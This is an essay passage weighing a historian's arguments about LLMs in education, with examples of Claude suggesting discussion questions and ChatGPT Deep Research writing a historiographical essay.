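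Burke writes that it would be great if everyone had a mentor for life, "a professorial version of Jiminy Cricket", the talking insect who serves as Pinocchio's conscience. He calls this impractical with human teachers and impossible with LLMs, both now and in any short-term future he can imagine. He gives hardly any argument for this beyond saying that it isn't what LLMs are or what they do. But he does say that lifelong education would require, among other things, deliberate design over a whole life and an expert who takes some responsibility for how it turns out, which is far more than a chatbot does when it explains fractions well.

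Bloom's result therefore doesn't refute Burke, and an excellent AI tutor wouldn't either. Nobody has yet spent a lifetime with a chatbot, so neither side has a trial to cite. But a beginner could get a lot out of a single semester with a good tutor, and Burke skips over that possibility to discuss the Jedi Master he says society can't afford.

Later in the same essay, he gets Claude to do a small part of a mentor's job. He asks it for the ten most interesting questions to think and learn about, and gets a list that includes "What is consciousness?" and "How should we live together?" Burke sees ways in which the questions are malformed or banal, but calls them "good enough" for an 18-year-old to start on with a skilled teacher. He then asks Claude to object to each of its questions and says some of the objections are good.

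This partly illustrates his argument, since he knew enough to notice what was wrong with the list. It also shows where the argument is too strong. Burke says it doesn't matter whether Claude is "right" about the questions, and for this purpose it doesn't, because a dull question wastes only ten minutes of a seminar. Users don't need to know a great deal before they ask AI for discussion questions, but they do before they rely on it for a legal brief, where an invented precedent can lose somebody the case.

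### How long these judgments last

In September 2025, Blevins asked ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which searches the web and writes a long report, for an essay on scholarship about the American state in the West. In six minutes it produced 7,000 words with no glaring mistakes and no invented sources. Blevins thought it was better, in certain respects, than any such essay Blevins had written as a PhD student. Its citations were odd, though. Instead of citing one well-known article directly, it cited a blog post that excerpted another post, which summarized a roundtable about the article. Blevins attributes this to paywalls.

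Blevins says a similar essay from 2024 would have been riddled with fabrications, and he concludes that historians can no longer dismiss LLMs as "autocomplete on steroids". His verdict on the essay is worth having because he chose a subject he knew thoroughly. He also warns that the post might be out of date in twelve months. He still considers the models "toxic for learning" in the classroom. Burke could use the episode as an example.

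Some of Burke's claims will hold up better than others as AI improves. People will probably need to know less to get good work out of it, which weakens what he says about prior knowledge. But students will also have more reason to let AI do their work, so the harm to learning could get worse. If beginners could get expert work from AI just by asking, Burke would need a different reason for them to spend years studying. He might say that understanding is worth having for its own sake. Res Obscura's *AI makes the humanities more important, but also a lot weirder*, by another historian, argues that generative AI makes humanistic skills more valuable, which is a more practical reason.

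Burke says very little about the more distant future, though he allows that LLMs may some day no longer be what people mean by AI. In the two essays, he doesn't discuss AI companies' forecasts, the risk of human extinction, transformative AI, which would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, or superhuman AI, which would outperform the best humans at most or all intellectual work. Some writers concerned with transformative or superhuman AI belong to effective altruism or accept longtermism, which Burke doesn't discuss either. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines effective altruism as a community that tries to use reason and evidence to improve the world as much as possible, and longtermism as the belief that effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics.
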